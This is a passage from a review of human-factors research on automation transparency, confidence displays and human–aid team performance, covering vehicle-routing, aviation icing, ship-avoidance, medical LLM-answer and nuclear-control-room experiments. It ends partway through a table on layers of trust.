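An average benefit is plausible for an aid that recommends one of several options. Van de Merwe and colleagues found the trend in this situation, among others, and the vehicle experiments are consistent with it. Rajabiyazdi is right that this does not mean transparency will help in any given system. Some displays do harm, as in a 2019 study by Adhikari and colleagues, cited by Rajabiyazdi, in which people felt they understood the system better when it disclosed more but performed worse.

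### Checking, persuasion or saved effort

The vehicle experiments do not show why people agree more with the advice when they see more of the reasoning. They may check the advice better and confirm that it is right. They may find advice more convincing when it comes with reasons, whatever those reasons are. Or they may use the display to avoid doing the work themselves.

If people check an aid's advice better, they should also catch more of its errors. The clearest example is the ship-avoidance task of Pharmer and colleagues. An earlier version of the aid ignored the rule that a ship should normally turn right and pass behind another ship. The researchers added the rule to the aid's calculation and told participants about the change. Participants using the new aid followed correct advice to turn left, against the rule, in 61% of cases, compared with 48% for the earlier aid. They also followed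 wrong advice less often (68% against 85%). But the participants came from two separate experiments, the aid's calculation had changed as well as what people were told about it, and each person saw only four wrong recommendations. Knowing that an aid has considered a familiar rule may help people judge its advice, but this comparison cannot prove it.

Participants in the vehicle experiments certainly did some checking. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, they could score a hit only by judging the program's information correctly, and they did this more often with the high-transparency screen. Unlike most operators, though, they had to give that judgement on every mission. In *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025), the fuller information made people's use of the advice more accurate only if they were good at controlling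 their attention. We would expect this if people have to read and compare the information to benefit from it, not just see that it is there.

The design of the high screen could explain why checking helps when the advice is good but not when it is bad. On a difficult mission, a student who works out the answer alone may make a mistake and reject a correct recommendation. The screen shows the calculation, so the student can follow it instead. When the Recommender is wrong, the student has to notice the flaw in the calculation, which is harder than following it.

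Relying on the displayed calculations also saves effort, and the evidence for this is fairly strong. In both the combined analysis and Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, people decided faster and reported less workload with the high-transparency display. In Loft and colleagues' experiment, people used the calculator less with that display. Saving effort becomes a problem when people stop checking the display against other information.

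Reminding people to check automated advice may not help them use it more accurately. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025), Tatasciore and Loft gave some participants a message when their trust was inappropriate, telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. The high-transparency screen again improved accuracy, speed, workload and trust, but the messages did not make people use the advice more accurately.

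The evidence that explanations persuade people is strongest for explanations in ordinary language. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier research in which people who received long written explanations tended to believe plausible ones without checking their accuracy or logic.

*Show me the evidence* (2026) tested an AI fact-checking system that gave people a verdict, an explanation and the underlying evidence. People who trusted the system more used the explanation more often (a correlation of 0.26) and the evidence less often (−0.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Explanations seem to appeal most to people who already trust the system, while sceptics check the evidence. The correlations don't show whether trust led people to use the explanations or the explanations led people to trust the system.

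*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) suggests that people respond to more than the look of an explanation. It tested counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to be different for the system to give another answer. A point explanation gives a single value at which the answer would change, and an interval explanation gives a range. Only interval explanations significantly increased reliance, and the effect disappeared when key facts about the case were hidden. If the mere presence of an explanation had persuaded people, hiding some facts should have mattered less. But the finding concerns how much people relied on the system, and more reliance is not always better.

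### An experiment on explanations and responsibility

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tried to separate the useful and harmful effects of explanations in a single experiment. Online, 200 people judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. They answered once, saw an AI system's answer and could then change their own. About half also saw how much each main fact about the car had influenced the system's answer.

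The original system was about 98% accurate. The researchers altered some of its input so that half of its answers were noticeably wrong. Participants received no feedback on their answers. After the task, they rated how transparent and competent the system was, and how responsible it was for the outcome.

Over the 12 cases, participants switched from a correct answer to the system's wrong one about once on average, and corrected a wrong answer 0.6 times. In a statistical model relating these changes to participants' ratings, people who found the system more transparent also thought it more competent and more responsible for the result, and both beliefs were associated with more wrong changes. When the model controlled for these beliefs, perceived transparency was associated with fewer wrong changes (a coefficient of −0.26). The indirect associations through trust and responsibility outweighed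 this, so higher perceived transparency was associated with more wrong changes overall (0.17).

Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations help people examine advice but also make them trust the system and hand over responsibility to it. Handing over responsibility may cause misuse that would not show up in trust ratings, because someone can doubt the system and still follow it, feeling that any mistake will be the system's fault. The safeguards Matschak and colleagues suggest include reminding users that the final decision is theirs.

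The experiment is weaker evidence about explanations than this conclusion suggests. The researchers assigned the explanations at random, but perceived transparency was only a rating people gave afterwards. People inclined to follow the system may have rated it more highly on everything. The correlation between receiving explanations and making wrong changes was 0.105, too small to distinguish from chance with 200 people. The correlations with trust and responsibility were about as small.

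The benefit of transparency is also uncertain. Perceived transparency and trust were highly correlated (0.77), which makes it hard to separate their effects in a model. Before any adjustment, people who found the system more transparent made slightly more wrong changes.

Matschak and colleagues stress that the two beliefs predicted bad changes but not good ones. Yet the overall relationship between perceived transparency and correcting a wrong answer was 0.17, the same as for bad changes. This looks more like a general willingness to change one's answer than a particular tendency to follow bad advice. That willingness doesn't help when the system is right only half the time, but it could raise accuracy when the system is right 90% of the time.

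The vehicle screens' results are easier to explain if people saved effort and relied on the system's calculations than if the screens persuaded them, because hit rates rose on average without a reliable loss of correct rejections. Persuasion is more plausible when people cannot work out the answer themselves and receive fluent reasons for it, as with Nguyen and colleagues' drone alerts.

Gegoff and colleagues suggest tracking users' eyes, or covering parts of the display until users uncover them, to find out what they read. Another useful test would be to show some users a display that looks the same but gives reasons from a different case. If they agree with the advice as often as users who see the correct reasons, the appearance of reasoning is enough to persuade them.

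## Whether to show how confident the system is

With the high-transparency screen, students in the vehicle experiments accepted more of the good advice but caught no more of the bad. It might help more to tell them which recommendations are likely to be wrong. A system can offer three kinds of information about this:

- Overall reliability, such as 75%, is the same on every mission.
- Confidence information is the system's estimate of how likely this particular recommendation is to be right, such as 90% on one mission and 60% on the next.
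- Uncertainty about the inputs concerns the information the system works from. For example, a planning aid might warn that it is unclear how much fog will slow a vehicle.

A system's confidence can be low even when its output is correct. Price (2012), in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, gives the example of a satellite navigation device. If it has found only a few satellites and its map is more than a year old, its confidence should be low, but it may still give the right directions.

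A warning about fog is more specific than the system's overall reliability figure, but the operator still has to work out whether the fog could change which vehicle is better. Confidence information combines all this into one figure, without the reasons behind it. Tatasciore and colleagues note that it overlaps with SAT Level 3, which covers projected outcomes, but they treat it separately because a probability doesn't show how the program works. Designers can therefore add it to a screen with any level of transparency.

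### Pilots and icing

The main evidence for showing confidence comes from aviation. In Sarter and Schroeder's 2001 experiment, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, pilots did worse with wrong advice about ice than with none. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) then tested whether confidence information would help. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that used a neural network to detect ice and advise on it. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, which Price gives as 70%. The other half saw its confidence for the current approach and the previous four.

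The pilots who saw the aid's confidence change had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better. According to Price, the group shown only the overall figure made twice as many errors.

Some pilots reported that they always rejected low-confidence advice, so they also rejected it when it was right. It is also unclear how much attention the confidence display took. The pilots had to watch a panel for equipment failures, and both groups missed every one. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the display added no burden, but Price points out that a test everyone fails cannot show a difference between the groups.

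### Confidence labels in the vehicle task

Tatasciore and colleagues added confidence information to the vehicle task. For 67 of the 131 students, a label on each recommendation described the Recommender as "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The other 64 saw no labels. All 131 used both the low-transparency and the high-transparency screens. The experimenters chose words because they are quicker to read than percentages, and explained in training that the labels meant 90% and 60%.

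The two labels were about equally common, and the Recommender was right 75% of the time overall. Out of 100 missions, about 50 were labeled "highly confident" and had five wrong recommendations, while the 50 labeled "somewhat confident" had 20. Students could therefore learn a lot from the label about where the errors were.

| | High instead of low screen | Labels instead of no labels | "Highly" instead of "somewhat" confident |
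|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | more | no difference | more |
| Wrong advice rejected | no difference | no difference | less |
| d′ | higher | no difference | no reliable difference |
| Lean towards agreeing | stronger | no difference | stronger |
| Time for a correct decision | shorter | no difference | shorter |
| Workload | lower | no difference | lower |

The "highly confident" label made students much more inclined to agree with the advice (d = 1.01 with the low screen and 0.72 with the high screen). But on "somewhat confident" missions they rejected more good advice as well as more bad advice, and over the whole experiment these effects cancelled out. The labels did not improve trust or usability ratings.

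Confidence labels had much the same effect on reliance with both screens, and the high-transparency screen raised the hit rate and d′ with or without labels. The experimenters had hoped that labels and transparency would work together. A "somewhat confident" label could prompt a student to study the bar graphs, so they expected the high-transparency screen to help most on missions with labels.

### Why the pilots gained and the students did not

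Tatasciore and colleagues point to what low confidence meant in each study. The pilots' aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high but only 25% of the time when it was low. Suppose that high and low confidence are equally common, and that someone who rejects wrong advice always makes the right choice instead. Two simple strategies would then give these shares of correct decisions:

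| | Students (90% and 60%) | Pilots (89% and 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always agree | 75% | 57% |
| Reject all low-confidence advice | 65% | 82% |

Even "somewhat confident" advice was right more often than wrong. A student who rejected all of it would avoid 20 errors in 100 missions but also lose 30 correct recommendations. The low-confidence advice pilots received was wrong three times out of four, so they could gain a lot by rejecting it, without judging the ice for themselves.

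The equal split is an approximation for the pilots. If their aid was right 70% of the time overall and its confidence was always either high or low, its confidence must have been high on about 70% of the approaches. Pilots who always agreed with the aid would then be right 70% of the time, and those who rejected its low-confidence advice would be right 85% of the time, which is still a large gain.

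### A rule for using confidence

Neither strategy uses what the person knows. A better rule is for the person to follow the advice when the system's stated confidence is higher than their own chance of being right in that case.

Suppose the Recommender is right on 60 of 100 missions labelled "somewhat confident", and an operator working alone would be right on 80 of them. When the two disagree, the operator should keep their own answer. If both are right on 50 missions, for example, only the operator is right on 30 and only the Recommender is right on 10. The difference is 20 missions regardless of how often both are right. If both were right on 55, the other two figures would be 25 and 5.

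By this rule, the operator accepts "highly confident" advice and decides alone on the other missions. The operator is then right 85% of the time, compared with 80% when always deciding alone and 75% when always agreeing. The labels don't help someone who would be right less than 60% or more than 90% of the time alone, because that person should treat all the advice the same.

Even for people in between, the gain is modest. It is largest, at 7.5 percentage points, for someone who is right 75% of the time alone. In Gegoff and colleagues' version of the task, students chose the right vehicle on 85% of missions without a recommendation, although they had 60 seconds instead of 25. Labels would add only 2.5 points for someone that accurate, so it is not surprising that the experiment found no benefit.

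When there are only two options, advice with a confidence below 50% is evidence for the other option. Advice that is right 25% of the time, for example, amounts to 75% reliable advice for the other option, so people should compare their own chance of being right with 75%.

Operators can accept advice when the system's stated confidence exceeds their own chance of being right, but this rule works only if the stated confidence is accurate for the kind of case at hand. Operators must also know how often they would be right themselves and have time to work out their own answer. The rule is suited to cases where accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice are equally serious mistakes. If the first could lose a vehicle and the second only wastes fuel, operators should accept the advice only when the stated confidence exceeds their own chance of being right by some margin.

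People with little time to check may use confidence differently. Tatasciore and colleagues contrast two groups of earlier studies. In one, Bartlett and McCarley asked people to judge, with an aid's help, whether an image had more blue or orange dots. Stating the aid's certainty as a rating, odds or a percentage did not improve their decisions. In the other, Wiczorek and Manzey found that alarms with several grades, such as "potentially too high" and "too high", worked better than on/off alarms. Their participants were doing another task at the same time, so the grades may have helped them decide which alarms to attend to.

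### Instructions and confidence at sea

Pharmer and colleagues used their ship-avoidance task, in which an aid called Caskade advises students which way to turn, to study both confidence information and instructions about the aid.

The 72 students in the first experiment read beforehand that Caskade considered safety, efficiency and the rule about passing behind the other ship. They were more willing than students with the earlier aid to follow correct advice to break that rule, but it is less clear whether this made them safer. Pharmer and colleagues conclude in their discussion of this experiment that the ships stayed farther apart than in the earlier study, but say in their general discussion that the distances were about the same. They suggest that Caskade may have been only slightly better than an unaided person, in which case following it more often would not help much.

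In the second experiment, all 56 students received these instructions, and half also saw Caskade's confidence as a percentage. The researchers made Caskade less confident and less accurate when it was harder to tell which turn was safer:

| | Hard | Medium | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 65–69% | 70–74% | 75–80% |
| Advice that was correct | 59% | 73% | 100% |
| Advice that students followed (both groups) | 64% | 73% | 81% |

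Students who saw the percentages followed the advice in 75% of cases, compared with 72% for the others. They accepted wrong advice slightly more often (61% against 51%) and trusted Caskade slightly less (7.2 against 8.1 out of 10), but neither difference was statistically significant. Their ships were no safer. With 28 students in each group and eight wrong recommendations, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

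Students may have learned little new from the percentages. They followed Caskade less on hard problems, and Pharmer and colleagues think the students had learned from the feedback after each trial that it made more mistakes there. The percentages also understated the differences in Caskade's accuracy, which ranged from 59% to 100% while the percentages covered only 15 points. On an easy problem, someone who expected to be right 85% of the time and applied the rule to a stated confidence of 80% would have overruled a perfect aid.

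By contrast, the instructions may have helped because they explained the advice to turn left. A student who knows the rule about turning right could otherwise mistake that advice for an error.

### Uncertainty in a language model's answer

A recommendation to send one of two vehicles needs only one confidence figure, but a language model's answer can contain several claims, some more doubtful than others. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested how finely to break down the uncertainty shown to users. They asked 192 people in the US, none with medical jobs, eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Each question came with an answer from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and half of these answers were wrong. Participants could also follow links or search the web.

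The study compared four groups of 48 people. One saw no uncertainty information, and another saw a single percentage for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the main claim, with a percentage for each. The fourth saw the answer with uncertain words shaded red.

| | None | Whole answer | Each step | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 83% | 77% | 82% | 89% |
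| Wrong answers accepted | 52% | 55% | 52% | 57% |
| Agreement overall | 67% | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| Accuracy of final decisions | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |

Only the group with shaded words agreed with the model significantly more often than the group without uncertainty information. They accepted more wrong answers as well as more correct ones, so they were no more accurate. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the shading reassures people, perhaps because the unshaded words look safe. The shading showed how likely the model was to choose each word, not how likely the claim was to be true. A word can be unlikely just because there were several good ways to make the point.

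People who saw the diagram checked less than people who saw no uncertainty information. They followed links on 32% of the questions, compared with 56%, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. They did not agree with the model more often. The researchers think people used the diagram as a substitute for checking. This is risky because the same model produced both the answer and the percentages.

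The groups differed in both format and detail, so the experiment cannot show which of the two mattered. The results still illustrate why the rule is hard to apply. People without uncertainty information rated their confidence in their own answers at 4.25 out of 5 on average, although only 66% of the answers were right. People shown a percentage for the whole answer (4.09) or for each step (3.96) were less confident. Their lower confidence may have been more realistic, but their answers were no better.

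### Explaining limitations beforehand

Designers can also explain what a system does badly before people start to use it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this with 418 people in the UK, who looked at 15 predictions about whether a skin lesion was a melanoma. Each prediction came with a map of the parts of the image that had influenced it and a score for how closely the image resembled the system's training data. The score is one way to show uncertainty about the input.

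Before the task, one group saw no examples of the system's predictions. Other groups saw confident predictions, unconfident ones or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the prediction a great deal.

Participants rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy, and the researchers compared both with six measures of the system's performance. Compared with showing no examples, explaining the limitation significantly changed how well trust ratings matched performance on three of the six measures, and how well accuracy estimates matched it on four. The explanation made no clear difference to answers on a general trust questionnaire once the researchers accounted for differences between people, such as their general tendency to trust AI. Showing examples without the explanation had little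 effect.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. Each person received one of five sets of 15 cases. The set explained about 31% of the variation in how well people's trust ratings matched the system's performance, while the introduction added about 3%. Part of this difference comes from how the researchers measured the match. The system was right more often in some sets than in others, so the same trust rating could be accurate for one set and far off for another. The set and the introduction mattered about equally for the trust ratings themselves, where the set explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction added 5.4%.

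The study also found no evidence that people's trust became better calibrated as they gained experience. Participants saw only 15 cases and did not know the correct diagnoses. They also never had to act on a prediction, so the study cannot show whether a warning about limitations would change how much people rely on the system.

### When the stated confidence is wrong

A system is overconfident if, for example, it is right in only 70% of the cases that it labels 90%. People who use the labels will then trust some bad advice too much. In the vehicle experiment, students were least likely to reject wrong advice when the Recommender was "highly confident", and Tatasciore and colleagues warn that this is a problem if the program has missed information. A program that has overlooked the rain, for instance, cannot lower its confidence to account for it. Warnings about inputs have the same weakness,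 since they cover only the gaps that the program can detect.

Price tested the opposite error, a figure that is too low. In an experiment, 100 young adults chose prescription drug plans with the help of an aid that stated a confidence of 25%, 50% or 75%. In one half of the experiment, the aid was right as often as it stated. In the other half, it was right 67% of the time whatever figure it showed. With the false figures, participants trusted the aid less when it showed 25%, and they chose correctly 74% of the time, compared with 80% when it showed 75%. None of the displays Price tested, which included numbers, a pie chart, words and cartoon faces, improved accuracy or trust compared with no display.

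People can learn to correct wrong figures if they find out each time whether the system was right. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge 50 times whether an AI system was right about which colour had the most dots in an animation. There were in fact equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning what the stated confidence meant. The system was right half the time. Accuracy in the first and last ten trials was:

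| Stated confidence | First ten trials | Last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly accurate | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when the system was wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a formula:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here c is the stated confidence, v is how likely the person thinks the system is to be right, b is the person's general trust in the system, and w is how strongly they respond to c. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes the stated confidence at face value. At the start, the average person had a b of 0.60 and a w of 0.69, and so took a stated 50% to mean about 65%. After each trial, the model adjusts b and w according to how far the person's expectation was from the result. A person facing an overconfident system can therefore learn to correct for it by lowering b.

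Reversed confidence is harder to correct for, because w has to become negative. In the group shown reversed confidence, 44% of participants were still right in at most 60% of the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% in the other groups. Their w had fallen to about zero, so they had learned to ignore the confidence figure but not to treat high confidence as low and low as high.

These results are probably better than designers can expect in practice. Participants received feedback after every trial, the error in the stated confidence never changed, and someone who used the confidence figures perfectly could have been right 97% of the time. An operator who rarely finds out whether the advice was right has little chance to learn to correct for such an error.

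Designers might deliberately misstate a system's confidence. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a study in which people made more accurate decisions when an AI system appeared more confident than it was. The paper's own method also improved people's decisions. It first makes a model's confidence accurate, then adjusts it using prospect theory, which describes how people weigh probabilities and risks. But the adjusted figure is no longer the system's chance of being right, so people who compare it with their own chance of being right may follow the less reliable judgment.

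If users will get little feedback, designers need to check the system's confidence figures for them. They can collect cases like those the system will handle, group them by stated confidence and count how often the advice was right in each group. They should repeat this when conditions change, because figures that were accurate in good weather may not be accurate in fog.

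## Judging the person and the system as a team

Accurate confidence figures are useful only if people decide better with the system than they would without it. Team performance is how well the person and the system perform together, usually measured as the share of correct decisions and sometimes also as the time they take. The figure means little unless it is compared with how well the person performs alone. If operators with the Recommender choose the right vehicle on 80% of missions, the program has helped those who would be right 69% of the time alone but harmed those who would be right 85% of the time.

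### Four benchmarks

A designer can compare team performance with four benchmarks:

- the person alone, to see whether the system helps at all
- the system alone, to see whether the person adds anything
- the better of the two, which a team could match by always leaving the decision to the stronger partner
- the best possible combination, which makes full use of what both partners know.

Many experiments leave out at least one of these. Tatasciore and colleagues compared two screens that both came with recommendations, so their experiment shows which screen is better but not whether either is better than having no Recommender. The system's performance alone is easy to add, because it is the reliability of the advice. People using Nguyen and colleagues' conversational interface did barely better than the system alone (71% against 70%).

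### The best possible combination

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, calculated how well a team would do under seven strategies and compared this with people's actual performance. Over three experiments, 113 participants judged whether images of blue and orange dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. They judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid that was right 93% of the time.

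In this calculation, d′ measures the ability to do the task itself, such as telling orange images from blue ones. In the vehicle experiments, it measured how well people told good advice from bad. Someone who accepts every recommendation has a d′ of 0 on the vehicle experiments' measure, but the same d′ as the aid on the task itself.

Suppose that the person and the aid each get a noisy reading of how orange an image is. The readings for orange and blue images differ on average by d′, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If the noise in one reading is unrelated to the noise in the other, the best strategy is to add the two readings after multiplying each by its own d′. In the sum, orange and blue images differ on average by d′person² + d′aid², and the standard deviation of the noise is the square root of that figure. Dividing the first by the second gives the best possible joint sensitivity:

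d′team = √(d′person² + d′aid²)

When the two colours are equally common and there is no bias towards either, a d′ of 1.0 means being right about 69% of the time, and a d′ of 1.35 means being right 75% of the time. A person and an aid with these values could reach a combined d′ of √(1.00 + 1.82), or about 1.68, and so be right 80% of the time. The weights don't have to be exact, since the result would still be about 80% if the person gave both readings equal weight.

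Most aids give a recommendation without the strength of the evidence behind it, which lowers the limit. The person should then lean towards the aid's answer and overrule it only on strong evidence. If the aid is right 75% of the time, the odds in favour of its answer are 3 to 1, so the person's own evidence for the other answer has to be stronger than 3 to 1. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a later study of the same problem, gives an approximation by Meyer and Kuchar for the best result with such advice:

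d′team = √(d′person² + d′aid² − 0.3 × d′person × d′aid)

For the same pair, this comes to about 1.55. The table compares it with simpler strategies, most of them from Bartlett and McCarley's list:

| Strategy | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Decide alone | 69% |
| Toss a coin whenever the two disagree | 72% |
| Accept the aid's answer in 75% of disagreements | 74% |
| Always accept the aid's answer | 75% |
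| Make the best use of a bare recommendation | 78% |
| Combine both readings in the best way | 80% |

A person who defers to the aid at random does worse than one who always agrees with it. To beat the aid, the person has to overrule it in the right cases.

The formula for the best combination also assumes that the partners' mistakes are unrelated. If an operator and the Recommender use the same faulty weather report, they will tend to be wrong at the same time. With a correlation of 0.5 between the noise in their readings, the best possible result in the example falls from 80% to 76%, hardly better than the aid alone. Agreement is therefore a poor sign of a good team. Srivastava and colleagues treated agreement with the Mars landing computer as shared awareness, but a person whose judgement always matches the computer's cannot correct its mistakes.

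### How far people fall short

The aid in the dot experiments helped, but the participants would have done better to accept all its answers. The results, rounded and averaged over the three experiments, were roughly:

| | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 84% |
| Person with the aid | 90% |
| Aid alone | 93% |
| Best possible combination | 96% |

With the aid, participants' d′ was 0.54 higher than when they worked unaided, 0.29 lower than that of the participant or the aid alone, whichever was better, and 1.00 lower than the best combination of the two would achieve. Their d′ was closest to what they would have achieved by accepting the aid's answer in 93% of disagreements, but the pattern of their answers shows that they did not use this strategy.

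In two of the three experiments, the aid also showed a number for the strength of its evidence, such as "Orange 2.14". Participants could have deferred to the aid when the number was high and relied on their own eyes when it was low. But they seem to have ignored the numbers, since their d′ rose about as much in those experiments (by 0.48 and 0.58) as in the one without numbers (by 0.55). They knew that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be right, but not how much more likely.

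Bartlett and McCarley favour the explanation that people leaned towards the aid's answer, but not far enough. On this account, their judgements shifted about half as much as would have been ideal, as if the aid were right a little less than 80% of the time, although the experimenters had told them it was right 93% of the time. Another explanation fits the data equally well, in which each person gives way to the aid in a fixed share of disagreements and this share varies widely between people. Bartlett and McCarley find this less plausible because it would mean that people have no common tendency.

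*Leaving money on the table* (2025) tested 127 people and found the largest gap between actual and ideal performance when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. People did not increase their reliance enough when they had more reason to rely on the aid.

In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley found that aids with 85% and 96% reliability improved people's judgements but one with 60% reliability did not. An aid that is right 60% of the time has a d′ of about 0.5, so even ideal use of it would raise the accuracy of the person in the worked example only from 69% to 71%.

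In practice, an aid can make a person less accurate, although according to the formula good use of one never does. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, cite an experiment by Metzger and Parasuraman in which people did worse with an unreliable aid than without one. They also cite Rieger and Manzey, who found that people under time pressure did worse with an aid than the aid would have done alone.

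Even when an aid alone is more accurate than the team, a person may still be worth keeping in the decision. Average accuracy counts every mistake equally, and a person who lowers it slightly may prevent a rare fatal one. Letting the aid decide alone may be right for tasks such as sorting images of dots.

### Explained advice and bare recommendations

Explanations might help people come closer to the best combination by showing them when to overrule the aid. Haag's (2026) meta-analysis in the *Journal of Decision Systems*, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, examined 33 studies in which people chose between set answers. Some studies compared explained advice with no advice, and others with the same kind of advice without an explanation. Haag gives the differences in standard deviations, on nearly the same scale as Cohen's d, and groups the studies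 by their risk of bias. A study might get a poor rating because it did not report how it assigned people to groups or excluded many participants from the analysis.

| | Explained advice against no advice | Explained advice against bare advice |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 4,589 | 7,706 |
| All studies | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| High risk of bias | no studies | 0.28 |

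Most of the benefit of explained advice comes from the recommendation itself. The average person with explained advice did better than about 70% of people without advice (an effect of 0.52), but better than only about 54% of people with a bare recommendation (an effect of 0.09).

Even the small benefit of explanations is doubtful, because studies at high risk of bias reported larger gains. Without them, the average effect falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant. In the comparison with no advice, by contrast, studies at lower risk of bias found a somewhat larger effect, though the difference could be due to chance.

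The type of explanation made no significant difference. The average effect was 0.11 for explanations of how much each fact counted, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations. Haag suggests that the match between the explanation and the task matters more, but the meta-analysis did not test this.

Haag's result does not contradict the vehicle experiments. The meta-analysis left out studies in which the same people worked under several conditions, as Tatasciore and colleagues' students did. It looked only at accuracy, while the high-transparency screen also saved time and reduced workload. The meta-analysis also does not compare people who received explanations with the system working alone, so it cannot show whether the people improved on the system's performance.

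### Nuclear power plant crews

Professional crews do more than choose between two answers. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson in which nuclear control room operators used simulators of a whole power plant. The first two concerned automation of individual components, such as controllers that regulate temperature or pressure and interlocks that block dangerous actions. Operators can easily miss what these devices are doing.

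Van de Merwe and colleagues write that crews with the transparent displays, which showed this activity, responded faster to faults, noticed more deviations in the plant's processes and achieved more of their goals, such as completing every step of a start-up. The benefit may have depended on the details of the interface. Britt, Skjerve and colleagues (2002), in *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs*, describe two experiments that seem to be the same ones. They found no clear effect on the joint performance of crew and automation in the first, changed the interface, and found a clear effect in the second.

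In the third experiment, automation carried out the operating procedures and controlled the whole plant during a cold start-up. Separate displays showed which part of a sequence was running, any alerts, the list of actions and what the automation had done so far. Without them, operators had to work out what was happening from the plant's readings. Crews with the displays noticed fewer deviations and checked less information, and the displays made no difference to their situation awareness, workload, achievement of goals or ratings of their own performance.

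Perhaps the new displays drew attention away from the plant, or made the automation seem to need less supervision. The experiment cannot separate these explanations from others. Slides by Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, appear to describe the same study. The crews were unfamiliar with automation that controlled a whole plant, and the researchers also varied the staffing, the overview displays and the difficulty of the scenarios.

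Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that transparency helps with automation of components, but that designers should be careful about assuming the same for automation that acts more independently. Neither kind of automation recommended decisions, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about screens like the Recommender's. They do show that a display can give accurate information about the automation and still leave a crew less aware of problems in the plant.

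### What laboratory tasks leave out

Most of the evidence on transparency comes from people who are not experts in the job being studied, as in 12 of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed. In a typical laboratory task, used by Zhang and colleagues, 36 students each sorted 1,200 shapes into two groups with and without an aid. Each student worked alone, had two seconds per shape and found out after each one whether the answer was right. Such tasks allow exact measurements but leave out at least three things that affect how well a team works.

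In a control room, an operator may notice that a colleague has accepted bad advice, and a supervisor may ask for a second check. Crews can also reinforce each other's mistakes. In the best case, adding a second operator with a d′ of 1.0 would raise the team's accuracy in the worked example from 80% to about 84%. But two operators who look at the same display and talk to each other do not judge independently, so the real gain would be smaller.

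Another difficulty is that aids rarely fail. The 131 students in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment completed 26,200 missions in total. If an aid gave wrong advice once in 1,000 decisions, those missions would have included about 26 errors, and most students would never have seen one. Experimenters therefore make their aids fail often, which probably keeps people more alert than they would be at work. Manzey and colleagues found that people who have never seen an aid fail are more likely to follow it when it does.

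Real failures can also differ from those in most laboratory tasks, where the aid simply gives a wrong answer. Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, lists other possibilities, including faulty sensors, automatic systems that work against each other and automation that hides a failing component. One of Skraaning's examples is the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, in 2018 and 2019. The aircraft's flight control software worked as intended but received unreliable input. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, cite emails between the developers and the regulator showing that the developers meant the software to work without the pilots noticing it. A bar graph of the software's calculations would not have helped pilots who didn't know the software was there.

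The third is long practice. Experienced operators are better at the task, so they have less to gain from an aid. With the aid from the worked example, someone with a d′ of 3.0 could improve only from 93% correct to 95%, while the novice could improve from 69% to 80%. Experience might also teach operators where the aid tends to fail, or years of good advice might make them stop checking it. A session of an hour or two cannot show which will happen.

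Results from simple tasks may therefore not carry over to professional work. Jamieson and Skraaning's example is a well-known pattern in which more automation improves routine work but makes people worse at handling its failures. In one of their simulator experiments, automated procedures made routine work more efficient without a measurable loss when the automation failed. However, most participants were engineers working alone, so this experiment also differed from a real control room. After twenty years of such studies, Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that general human factors models have been of little use for predicting how people perform in realistic settings.

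In realistic experiments, however, professional crews are hard to recruit and many things vary at once. One solution is to use both methods. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tested formerly licensed operators in a full-scale simulator to check the results of earlier experiments. A former operator on the research team played the senior member of the crew, which gave participants a colleague while keeping conditions as similar as possible for all of them.

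## How people differ in trust and in their use of transparency

Operators who use the same simulator, work with the same colleague and see the same display can still trust a system to different degrees. In 2015, Hoff and Bashir reviewed research on trust in automation and sorted the reasons for such differences into three layers:

| Layer | What shapes it | When researchers can measure it |
|---|---|---|
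| Dispositional trust | lasting characteristics, such as personality, age and culture | before first use |
| Situational trust | the difficulty and risk of the task, and the person's expertise, self-confidence, mood and workload | expertise before first use, mood and workload only at the time |
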